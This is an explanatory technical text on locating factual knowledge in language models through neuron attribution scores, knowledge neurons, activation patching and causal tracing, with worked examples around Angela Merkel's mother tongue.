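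*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) uses the model itself to put an activation vector into words. The method takes the vector from one prompt and inserts it into another that asks the model to describe it. For example, a researcher could take the layer 10 vector at the end of Merkel's name and insert it in place of "X" in "X is a person whose mother tongue is". The model can answer in whole phrases, not just single tokens. But if it answers "German", the vector may have contained only Merkel's identity, because the layers after the insertion point can look up her language, as they do on an ordinary prompt.

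Researchers can also apply the output matrix directly to the weights, without running a prompt. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) multiplied it by the value vectors of individual MLP neurons to list the words each neuron promotes. They found that many of the lists corresponded to recognizable concepts. A neuron whose highest-scoring words were "German", "Deutsch" and "Austrian" would be an obvious candidate to examine on the Merkel prompt.

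Ignoring normalization, a neuron with activation a and value vector v adds a(u · v) to the score of "German", where u is that word's row in the output matrix. With a = 3 and u · v = 0.5, it adds 1.5. This multiplies the odds of "German" by about 4.5 compared with a word whose score the neuron does not change. However, the value vector may act mainly on components in later layers, and then the words it appears to promote are poor evidence of what the neuron does.

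## Scoring neurons by their contribution to an answer

A researcher could measure a neuron's whole effect on the answer, including its effect through later layers, by setting the neuron to zero, running the model again and seeing how far the probability of "German" falls. Qwen2.5-7B has about 530,000 MLP neurons, so testing each one at 20 runs per second would take more than seven hours for a single prompt. Testing every pair would take over 200 years.

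Attribution scores take less computation than intervening on every neuron. They estimate each neuron's effect from a small number of runs, so researchers only have to intervene on the neurons with the highest scores.

### Gradients and saturation

Many attribution scores use the gradient ∂y/∂a, the rate at which an output y changes when a neuron's activation a changes slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to adjust weights, computes the gradients for all neurons in one backward pass. The simplest score multiplies each neuron's activation by its gradient:

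score = a × ∂y/∂a

If the graph of y against a is a straight line, the score is exactly how much y falls when a is set to zero. Otherwise it can be badly wrong. Suppose y = min(1, a), so that y rises with a until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At a = 2, a small change in a doesn't change y, so the gradient and the score are both 0. But setting a to zero would lower y from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients avoid this error by averaging the gradient over the whole range from zero to the actual activation:

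integrated gradient = a × ∫₀¹ ∂y(αa)/∂a dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the range and 0 over the second. The average is 1/2, so the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is correct. In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over a fixed number of steps, such as 10 or 20.

For a single neuron, the integral equals y(a) − y(0), the effect of setting that neuron to zero, so the method would only be a slower way to run the same test. It saves time when researchers scale many neurons up from zero together, because each backward pass then contributes to all their scores. Scaling them together also lets integrated gradients give nonzero scores to redundant neurons that one-at-a-time tests can miss. Suppose y = min(1, a + b), with a and b both equal to 1. Setting either neuron alone to zero leaves y at 1, so one-at-a-time tests give each a score of zero. If both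 rise from zero together, each gets a score of 1/2, and the two scores add up to the effect of removing both.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used integrated gradients to look for the neurons behind individual facts. They studied a version of BERT with 12 layers and 3,072 MLP neurons per layer, which had to fill in the blank in prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". For each fact, the procedure has four steps:

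1. Write several prompts that express the fact in different words. The 34 relations they used had 8.6 templates each on average.
2. For each prompt, compute the integrated gradient of every MLP neuron at the blank, with the probability of the correct answer as y.
3. Keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score on that prompt.
4. Of these, keep only the neurons that pass on a large share of the prompts, initially 70%.

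The last step should remove neurons that respond to the wording. A neuron that helps continue "The mother tongue of" might get a high score on the Merkel prompt, but it should drop out when the prompt becomes "Angela Merkel spoke the language".

Running 20 steps separately for each of the model's 36,864 neurons would take more than six million backward passes for a fact with nine prompts. The procedure took 13.3 seconds, so it presumably scales many neurons together.

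Dai and colleagues found 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact on average, mostly in the top layers. The number is small partly because they adjusted the 70% threshold for each relation until the average was between two and five. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. So some of the neurons for Merkel's mother tongue would probably also be in the set for Catherine Deneuve's.

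Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. A comparison set of neurons was chosen by activation alone and filtered the same way. Setting those to zero lowered the probability by only 1.47%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.27%. A neuron can therefore be strongly active without having much effect on the answer.

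The knowledge neurons also responded to new text. Their average activation was 0.485 on web passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer (with the answer hidden), 0.019 on passages that mentioned only the subject, and −0.018 on random passages.

### Whether a lower probability shows storage

The 29% is a relative change, so if the probability of "German" were 0.60, it would fall to about 0.43, and "German" would probably still be the model's answer. In a 2021 forum thread, also titled *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, a commenter, Paul, pointed out that the model evidently retained a lot of information about a fact after losing that fact's knowledge neurons. He added that a model can be fragile, so breaking its recall of a fact does not show where the fact is stored. He also thought the doubling experiment added little, because the neurons were chosen for 
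raising the probability of the answer when activated, so activating them more should raise it further whatever their function. The person who posted the paper replied that finding even part of where a fact is stored would be progress, and that experiments could settle most of the objections.

*Knowledge neurons* might also be the wrong name. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same approach to locate neurons for grammar, including agreement between a determiner and its noun, as in "this book" and "these books". One neuron for plurals appeared for every determiner pair tested, and suppressing it affected the model's choice between singular and plural. A neuron for singulars had a similar but weaker effect. The grammar neurons were about as localized as the fact neurons and tended to be in the same layers, which contradicts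 the earlier view that models handle syntax in lower layers than meaning.

Niu and colleagues also point out that edits to knowledge neurons have low reliability for both grammar and facts. An edit can shift the probabilities without changing which word is most likely. They conclude that such a shift is not enough to show that the neurons store the knowledge.

The unreliable edits are stronger evidence against knowledge neurons than the finding that some neurons specialize in grammar. If four neurons held the whole Merkel fact, changing them should change the answer. A defender of knowledge neurons could argue that some neurons would naturally specialize in grammar, since the model has learned that too.

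### Neurons that depend on the wording

The fourth step of the procedure assumes that different phrasings of a fact use the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this assumption by finding the neurons for each phrasing separately and calculating:

consistency = (neurons found for at least two phrasings) / (neurons found for any phrasing)

They classified a fact as inconsistent if this score fell below a threshold. They used three scoring methods to reduce the risk that the result depended on one. All three methods classified 42% of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in Llama-2-7B and 77% in Llama-3-8B. The percentages depend on the threshold, but the scores themselves were low. In Llama-3-8B, even the consistent facts had average scores below 0.2.

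The scores might simply be noisy, with small differences between prompts pushing different neurons over the threshold. The researchers therefore erased the neurons by setting their weights to zero, then checked the original prompt, other phrasings and unrelated questions. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The table shows the results for the inconsistent facts in Llama-3-8B, where higher scores mean a more successful erasure or less damage to unrelated answers:

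| Neurons erased | Original prompt | Other phrasings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found for the original prompt | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Found for any phrasing | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| High and steady scores across phrasings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Erasing the neurons found for one phrasing had almost no effect on the others, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Erasing all the neurons found for any phrasing worked better but damaged the model. Choosing neurons by their average score across phrasings, minus a penalty for variation, was the best compromise. Even then, the erasure score on the original prompt was only 0.34, so other components could often still produce the answer.

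Chen and colleagues respond to critics such as Niu by revising the idea of knowledge neurons. They propose that the neurons are tied to a query rather than a fact, and that attention selects which ones become active. When they suppressed the strongest attention scores on a prompt, the activations of that prompt's knowledge neurons fell, while those of neurons for other phrasings hardly changed. On this view, a model could use different neurons to produce "German" after "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and after "Angela Merkel spoke the language".

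Different phrasings may share some components, since the sets that Elhelo and colleagues found also worked on new phrasings. A score computed on one prompt can miss these components if other neurons matter more for that wording.

High scores can also come from neurons that have little to do with the fact. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, adapted the knowledge-neuron method to Llama-2-7B by turning questions into multiple choice, so that the model only had to produce a letter. Some of the neurons with high scores turned out to promote option letters such as "A", or common words such as "and". The researchers reduced the influence of these neurons by multiplying each neuron's score by:

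log(number of queries / (number of queries that select the neuron + 1))

The score of a neuron selected for 9 of 1,000 queries is multiplied by about 4.6, while the score of one selected for 499 is multiplied by about 0.7. The researchers also removed the most common neurons entirely. To test the result, they changed the selected neurons and measured the ratio of the effect on related questions to the effect on unrelated ones. For questions on six school subjects, the adapted original method gave a ratio of 1.0, so the neurons mattered no more for their own subject than for others. With the correction, the ratio was 4.4 when they boosted the neurons and 5.6 when they suppressed them.

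The correction makes the neurons more specific, but the comparison is between subjects such as biology and physics. Neurons that passed this test for the Merkel fact might still affect every question about languages.

### Single facts and shared abilities

In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that researchers can localize abilities but not individual facts. For each of 1,000 facts, they had GPT-4o rewrite the prompt four times. For example, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" and "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is" both have the answer "French". In the language model GPT-J, the knowledge-neuron method selected about 15 neurons per prompt, and the overlap between two phrasings of the same fact averaged 37.3% (the paper's introduction gives 27.5%).

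They also compared knowledge neurons with random ones. Doubling the activations of knowledge neurons raised the probability of the correct answer in 85.1% of cases, compared with 72.3% for random neurons. Setting knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability in 72.4% of cases, compared with 82.6% for random neurons. These percentages reflect only the direction of the change, not its size, so the result does not contradict the much larger average effect that Dai and colleagues found in BERT.

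To find neurons linked to an ability, Huang, Liu and colleagues averaged each neuron's scores over many examples of a task and kept the neurons with extreme averages. They split 1,600 school maths problems into two sets and selected neurons for each. In Llama-2-7B, the two selections overlapped by 96.42%, although each contained only about 0.14% of the MLP neurons. In Llama-2-13B, removing the neurons selected for a task that involves recognizing emotions reduced accuracy on that task from 32.0% to 5.4%, while removing random neurons did not reduce it.

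The gap between 96% and 37% is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 96% comes from comparing averages over hundreds of examples, which cancel out much of the noise, while the 37% comes from comparing single prompts. A fairer test would split hundreds of phrasings of the Darrieux fact into two halves, average the scores within each half, and compare the two averages.

The selected neurons were also not specific to one ability. Removing the neurons selected for the maths problems lowered accuracy on classifying film reviews by 37 percentage points. Accuracy on the maths problems could not fall, because the unmodified model solved none of them. The neurons may partly reflect something that several tasks need, such as following the format of the question.

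### Scoring a neuron's direct contribution

Yu and Ananiadou avoid gradients altogether. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2024), they score a neuron by reading the residual stream as the logit lens does, once without the neuron's contribution and once with it:

score = log p("German" | x′ + aᵢvᵢ) − log p("German" | x′)

Here x′ is the residual stream just before the MLP block adds its output, and aᵢvᵢ is neuron i's contribution. One forward pass gives all the activations needed to score every neuron.

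Using probabilities accounts for competing words. A neuron that adds 6 to the score of "German" and 4 to the score of every other word has the same effect as one that adds 3 to "German" and 1 to the others, because only the differences matter. Taking logarithms prevents the last layers from dominating. Suppose one neuron raises the probability of "German" from 0.1% to 1%, and a later one raises it from 5% to 50%. The later neuron adds far more percentage points, but both multiply the probability by ten, so they get the same contribution score. In Llama-7B, which has 32 layers, ranking neurons by the plain increase in probability selected only neurons in layers 23 to 31, while ranking them by the increase in log probability also selected neurons from layer 17 onwards.

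Yu and Ananiadou tested the score on trivia questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. Removing the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B, and from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT-2 large. Seven other scores that also needed only a forward run produced smaller drops. Yu and Ananiadou did not compare their method with integrated gradients.

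A score of this kind finds the neurons that write the answer, which they call value neurons. It misses neurons in earlier layers that cause the value neurons to become active, which they call query neurons. To find them, they take the dot product of what an earlier neuron writes and what a value neuron detects:

query score = (a_q v_q) · k_v

The subscript q stands for the earlier neuron, and k_v is the value neuron's key. For example, a neuron in layer 6 might identify Merkel without promoting "German". If its output matches the key of a neuron in layer 22 that promotes "German", the layer 6 neuron still helps produce the answer.

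They also apply both scores to attention heads by splitting each head into small units, each with its own reading and writing vectors. In the two models, the typical route ran from MLP neurons in shallow and middle layers to attention units in middle and deep layers, and then to MLP neurons in deep layers.

Removing the top 200 attention units and top 100 MLP neurons for each question reduced the probability of the correct answer by 99.2% in GPT-2 large and 99.6% in Llama-7B. Removing 300 random ones reduced it by 0.14%. Removing the top 1,000 query neurons reduced it by 95% in both models, compared with 1.1% for 1,000 random neurons. The selected neurons are therefore necessary, at least as a group, even though they are few compared with the more than 350,000 MLP neurons in Llama-7B.

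The experiments do not show that the neurons are specific to one fact. Removing the top value neurons for the Merkel prompt might also stop the model from saying "German" in any other context. Yu and Ananiadou did test specificity for whole attention heads. Removing the top 1% of heads for one type of answer in Llama-7B lowered the probability of answers of that type by 48.2% and of unrelated types by 8.7%.

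Value neurons were also easier to interpret, because most promoted words related to the answer, while few query neurons did. This makes sense if query neurons mainly identify the subject, as the entity cells of Yona and colleagues seem to do in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B. In that case, someone who scores only direct contributions would conclude that the Merkel fact is in the deep layers, even if the model looked it up much earlier.

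### Estimating the effect of a patch

All the scores so far ask what a neuron contributes compared with nothing. Often a more useful comparison is with another prompt. Activation patching copies a neuron's activation from a run on "The mother tongue of Catherine Deneuve is" into a run on the Merkel prompt and measures the change in some quantity m, such as the score of "German" minus the score of "French". Attribution patching estimates that change without making the copy:

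estimated change in m = (a_Deneuve − a_Merkel) × ∂m/∂a

Computing this for every neuron in the model takes one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass on the Merkel prompt. The estimate is first-order, meaning it extends the slope at the Merkel activation in a straight line, so it works well when the two activations are close or the model is nearly linear between them.

Saturation again makes the estimate inaccurate. If m = min(1, a), moving a from 2 to 0 lowers m by 1, but the estimated change is 0. Moving a from 0.5 to 3 raises m by 0.5, but the estimate is 2.5. Averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations reduces the error but requires more backward passes.

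RelP (relevance patching) keeps the same formula and the same single backward pass, but computes the gradient differently. The forward run is unchanged. In the backward pass, RelP treats part of each nonlinear operation as a constant:

- In normalization, it holds the number that divides the vector constant.
- In the Swish function, which multiplies x by a factor σ(x) between 0 and 1, it holds the factor constant.
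- In attention, it holds constant the weights that determine how much a head copies from each position.

For example, at x = −1.28, Swish has a slope of zero and an output of −0.28. Activation times gradient therefore gives the input a score of 0. RelP treats the sigmoid factor as a constant 0.22 and gives the input a score of −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which is the whole output.

Gated neurons need one more rule because they multiply two numbers. If the numbers are 3 and 2, multiplying each by its gradient gives a score of 6, so the two scores add up to 12, twice the product. RelP halves each score so that they add up to 6.

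RelP holds the attention weights constant, so it doesn't count a neuron's effect on which words a head attends to, such as making the head attend to "Merkel" instead of another word. This could be a serious omission for facts if attention selects the relevant neurons, as Chen and colleagues argue.

### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used RelP to compare circuits of neurons with circuits of sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. They questioned the assumption that a circuit of neurons would be too large to be useful, which had led many researchers to use sparse autoencoder features instead.

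The main task was subject-verb agreement. The model read the start of a sentence, such as "The athlete that the managers like", and had to give "does" a higher probability than "do". Each sentence was paired with one whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. The researchers scored the units on 300 pairs for each of four sentence patterns, took the units with the highest scores as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs. The same neuron at two token positions counted as two units.

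They judged the circuits by two measures. For faithfulness, they replaced every unit outside the circuit with its average activation. For completeness, they did this to the circuit itself and left the other units alone. In both cases, m is the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no units) / (m of the whole model − m with no units)

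completeness = (m without the circuit − m with no units) / (m of the whole model − m with no units)

"No units" means that every unit has its average activation. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4 for the whole model and 0 with no units. If m is 3.8 with only the circuit and 0.4 without it, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.1. Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient, and completeness tests whether it is necessary.

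Earlier comparisons had often used the output of the MLP block as the neuron-based alternative to SAE features. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the hidden neurons, before the matrix of value vectors (the down-projection) mixes them together, and found circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the hidden neurons, unlike the output vector, have a privileged basis.

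With integrated gradients, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than SAE circuits to work as well. RelP eliminated this difference, and about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. It needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. Neuron circuits were also small when the researchers used zero as the comparison instead of the partner sentences. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusions.

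A sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves part of each activation unexplained and takes extra computation to train. If neurons work as well, researchers can avoid both problems. However, the comparison used only one family of SAEs for each group of models, so better SAEs might produce smaller circuits.

A list of neurons is only part of a circuit, because it does not show how they affect one another. The researchers also scored the connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, using the later neuron's activation as the output. They needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness, so even a small set of neurons can be connected in complicated ways.

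### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also examined a task closer to factual recall. They gave the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this one, the model has to identify the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin. RelP selected 257 neurons for this question. The researchers used automatically generated descriptions to pick out 23 of them and sort those into six groups, including one for Texas, one for producing a capital and one for producing "Austin".

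They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, generally in the way their labels suggested. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the group for the general idea of a state did not change the top answer. The researchers chose both the groups and the strength of each intervention by hand, so the results are evidence that the labelled neurons can control the answer, but not that the model uses only those neurons.

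Changing the activation of one neuron in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of the capital in most of the 50 examples. The neuron's description was about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. It therefore seems to help the model get from a state to its capital, but it can't contain the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, since it has the same effect for other states.

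The same approach could help test whether the model uses Germany as an intermediate step to reach "German". If it does, neurons for Germany should have high scores on the Merkel prompt, and replacing their activations with those for France should produce "French". Otherwise, that replacement should have less effect.

The agreement results do not show how many neurons such a fact would take. Choosing between two verb forms is a much narrower task than choosing one language from dozens, and the test sentences followed the same patterns as the ones used to find the circuit. The circuits contained only MLP neurons, so the attention heads kept working throughout. Faithfulness and completeness do not measure specificity, so the 200 neurons could matter for many other tasks too. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

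## Changing activations during a run

After using attribution scores to pick candidate neurons, a researcher still has to change their activations while the model runs to find out what the neurons do. The result depends on what replaces the original activations and on how the change affects the rest of the model.

### Zero, average or another prompt's value

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of prompts. Resample ablation sets it to its value on one other prompt, such as the one about Catherine Deneuve.

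Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the Merkel prompt, 4 on average over prompts about people's mother tongues, and 3.8 on the Deneuve prompt. If each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the score of "German", the direct effects are:

| Ablation | New activation | Change in the score of "German" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2.5 |
| Mean | 4 | −0.5 |
| Resample | 3.8 | −0.6 |

Most of the zero-ablation effect has little to do with Merkel, because it comes from removing an amount that the neuron adds on every prompt of this kind. Later components may also rely on that constant amount. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used mean ablation because zero ablation gave noisy results. The model's task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The averages came from sentences with three different names,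 because averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task.

Zero ablation can also put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, suggests using zero ablation when no contrasting prompt is available.

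### Copying in either direction

Activation patching can copy a component's activation in either direction between two prompts that differ in one respect. Here the clean prompt is about Merkel and the corrupted prompt is about Deneuve:

- To restore the answer (denoising), run the Deneuve prompt with the component's activation from the Merkel run, and see whether "German" comes back.
- To corrupt the answer (noising), run the Merkel prompt with the activation from the Deneuve run, and see whether "German" disappears.

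Let m be the score of "German" minus the score of "French". The two effects are:

restoring effect = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

corrupting effect = (m_clean − m_patched) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

For example, let m be 4 on the Merkel prompt and −3 on the Deneuve prompt, a gap of 7. If restoring one MLP block's output raises m from −3 to 0.5, the effect is 3.5/7, or 0.5. If corrupting the same block lowers m from 4 to 2.6, the effect is 1.4/7, or 0.2. Restoring the block recovers half of the gap, but corrupting it removes only a fifth, so other components probably carry some of the same information.

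Patching only finds components that treat the two prompts differently. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with the same sentence about Joe Biden. This finds components that distinguish the two people, but misses any that deal with political leaders or make the answer a country, because those work the same way on both prompts. Similarly, comparing Merkel with Deneuve would miss a neuron that makes the model name a language. To find it, a researcher could keep Merkel and change the question from her language to her birthplace.

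### When two components do the same job

Ablating redundant components one at a time can miss them, but restoring them one at a time can reveal them. If y = max(a, b), either component alone is enough to bring y to 1, whereas y = min(a, b) needs both. The table shows the tests for a, and those for b give the same results:

| Test | y = max(a, b) | y = min(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Set a to 0 when both are 1 | y stays at 1 | y falls to 0 |
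| Set a to 1 when both are 0 | y rises to 1 | y stays at 0 |

Corrupting activations misses components that can replace each other, which Heimersheim and Nanda compare to an OR gate. Restoring activations misses components that only work together, which they compare to an AND gate. Researchers therefore need both tests.

Real models have both kinds of structure. GPT-2 small still did well on Wang and colleagues' sentences when they removed any single MLP block except the first. When they removed all the MLP blocks after the first, it could no longer do the task. Testing groups of blocks would reveal such redundancy, but a model with 30 MLP blocks has more than a billion possible groups.

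A successful restoration also doesn't show that the restored component stores anything. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and promotes "Prize". Restoring the neuron's activation alone brings back "Prize", because that activation already includes the head's effect. Restoring the head alone does nothing if "Peace" is still corrupted.

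### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the restoring direction to look for the layers that recall facts. They tested 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, completed correctly. Their method, causal tracing, has three steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save every activation. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0%.
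2. Run it again with random noise added to the token vectors of the subject, such as "Angela Merkel". The noise had three times the standard deviation of the token vectors, and the average probability fell to about 8.5%.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved activation at one layer and one token position. Measure how much the probability rises, then do the same for every other layer and position.

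The noise lowered the probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoration also worked well in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there.

Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention heads separately to distinguish their effects. Restoring a single layer's output generally made a negligible difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, peaking around layer 17, while attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention was more important at the end of the prompt.

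In another test, Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at the last subject token but kept the MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring a low layer then had almost no effect, while restoring a higher layer worked nearly as well as before. This suggests that the MLP blocks in between are essential to processing the subject's name. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLP blocks retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They later tested this by editing the weights of one such block.

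The pattern is an average, and individual facts can differ from it. For example, the decisive token for the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters was "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric". The result is also imprecise because ten MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL contain 64,000 neurons.

Meng and colleagues again found a large role for MLP blocks at the last subject token in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, but attention in the first layers mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP blocks are important in GPT-based models but finds that attention matters more than MLP blocks in Qwen-based ones.

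### How the choice of test moves the peak

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. They compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it with a similar one, such as "the Colosseum" for "the Eiffel Tower". When they restored five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak barely stood out with replaced subjects. The peak was two to five times higher with noise across different numbers of restored blocks.

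Noise may break the model in ways unrelated to the missing fact. Zhang and Nanda found some evidence for this in the attention heads that copy "Mary" in the sentences about Mary and John. These heads normally give the correct name 58% of their attention. When the researchers swapped the names, the heads were just as selective but preferred the other name. When they added noise instead, the heads split their attention almost evenly between the names, 26% to 21%. The researchers do not claim that results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, replacing tokens produced a sharper peak than adding noise did.

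The two corruptions also remove different information. Noise can hide almost everything about Merkel. Replacing her name with Deneuve's preserves what the two have in common, such as being famous European women, so a restored activation only has to supply what distinguishes them.

The measure of success matters as well, because probabilities do not change in proportion to scores. Adding 2 to the score of "German" raises its probability from 1% to about 7%, or from 50% to about 88%, depending on the starting point. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers at the last token of the subject and divided by the total for the middle tokens of the subject:

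| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token seems far more important than the middle ones when researchers replace subjects and measure probabilities, but the middle tokens matter more when researchers add noise and measure score differences.

Restoring several layers together also exaggerates the peak. Zhang and Nanda compared joint restoration with restoring the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed peak. The layers may do something together that none can do alone, or restoring all of them may stop corrupted information from re-entering between them. In either case, the result applies to the whole window, not to its middle layer.

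Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens and measuring score differences. Score differences can also mislead, because a patch that damages the model may lower the score of "French" without raising the score of "German", so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer's score separately. After these comparisons, the evidence that MLP blocks process the subject's name still looks fairly good, but the evidence for a narrow band of layers looks much weaker.

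### Three stages of recall

Causal tracing shows where a restored activation helps, but not how the model combines the subject with the question. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this by blocking attention from the last token of a prompt to chosen earlier tokens. They blocked it across nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and tested about 1,200 facts in each model.

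Blocking attention to the words outside the subject, such as "mother tongue", lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, but this effect peaked in later layers. The end of the prompt therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and about the subject later.

Before that, the subject's own vector changes. Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to list the 50 highest-scoring words at the last token of the subject. They measured the share of these words, excluding common ones, that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose with depth to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". When they set the outputs of ten early MLP blocks to zero at that token, the share at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL fell by about 88%. Removing attention outputs instead reduced it by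 less than 30%.

In the third stage, attention selects the answer. The researchers translated each attention layer's output at the end of the prompt into words and checked whether the top word was the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, the two matched in at least one layer for 68.2% of the facts, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. When the last token could not attend to the subject, the figure for attention fell to 30.2%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the attention heads were not simply copying the subject's top word.

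For Merkel, this would mean that early MLP blocks add many associations at the end of her name, perhaps "chancellor", "Berlin" and "German". Information from "mother tongue" would then reach the position of "is", and attention heads in higher layers would pick out "German". The first stage is consistent with most entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B being in early layers.

The heads may also store part of the fact. In 30.2% of the cases in GPT-2 XL where attention produced the answer, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights alone linked a subject token to the answer. These links were spread over 150 heads.

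The evidence for the first stage is less direct than the evidence from the blocking experiments. The logit lens can be inaccurate in early layers, and a word from a Wikipedia paragraph is an association rather than a fact. For example, "German" in a list could reflect Merkel's nationality as easily as her language. The blocking experiments are also limited, because when attention is blocked in some layers, other layers can still pass on the same information.

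### Which layers a fact needs

Hochman and colleagues studied the first stage more closely, using prompts like the one about Merkel's mother tongue. They devised two operations to find which layers must process the name before the model can answer.

The lock operation takes the vectors at the positions of "Angela Merkel" after some layer and gives the same vectors to every later layer. Other tokens can still read the name, but the model cannot process it any further. If the answer is still "German", the name needed no more processing. The researchers looked for the earliest layer after which they could lock the vectors and still get this answer.

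The isolate operation tests whether all the layers up to that point are necessary. It sends the name's vectors through a chosen set of layers, feeding the output of each directly into the next. The layers in between receive activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, so any information they pass on favours "English". If the model still outputs "German", processing Merkel's name didn't require those layers.

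A search then builds a path by making the longest jump that works at each step. In the researchers' illustration, the lock operation works from layer 9. Feeding Merkel's token vectors straight into layer 5 produces "English", but feeding them into layer 4 still produces "German". The longest jump that works from layer 4 leads to layer 8.

To look for a second path, the researchers ran the search again and let it continue past the layer where the lock operation first worked. They tested 2,000 facts in each of two models:

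| | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer after which the name needs no more processing | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average path length, counting the token vectors as a step | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the second path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average layer where the second path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

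For about a third of the facts, the researchers could also join the beginning of one path to the end of the other and get a third path that worked. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each fact is stored in one layer. However, two-thirds of the first paths in Llama skip no layers.

The finished vectors for a name are often not enough by themselves for the model to recall a fact. The researchers gave the later layers these vectors but replaced all the earlier ones with another person's. Llama then failed on 44.5% of the facts and Qwen on 56.1%. When processing the words after the name, the models apparently draw on several stages of the name's processing.

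The lock operation puts the end of this processing at about layer 5 of 32 in Llama, much earlier than causal tracing might suggest with its peak at layer 15 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. The models differ, but so do the tests. Causal tracing restores only one token's vector, so later layers can mix noise from the rest of the name back into it, whereas the lock operation keeps the whole name clean.

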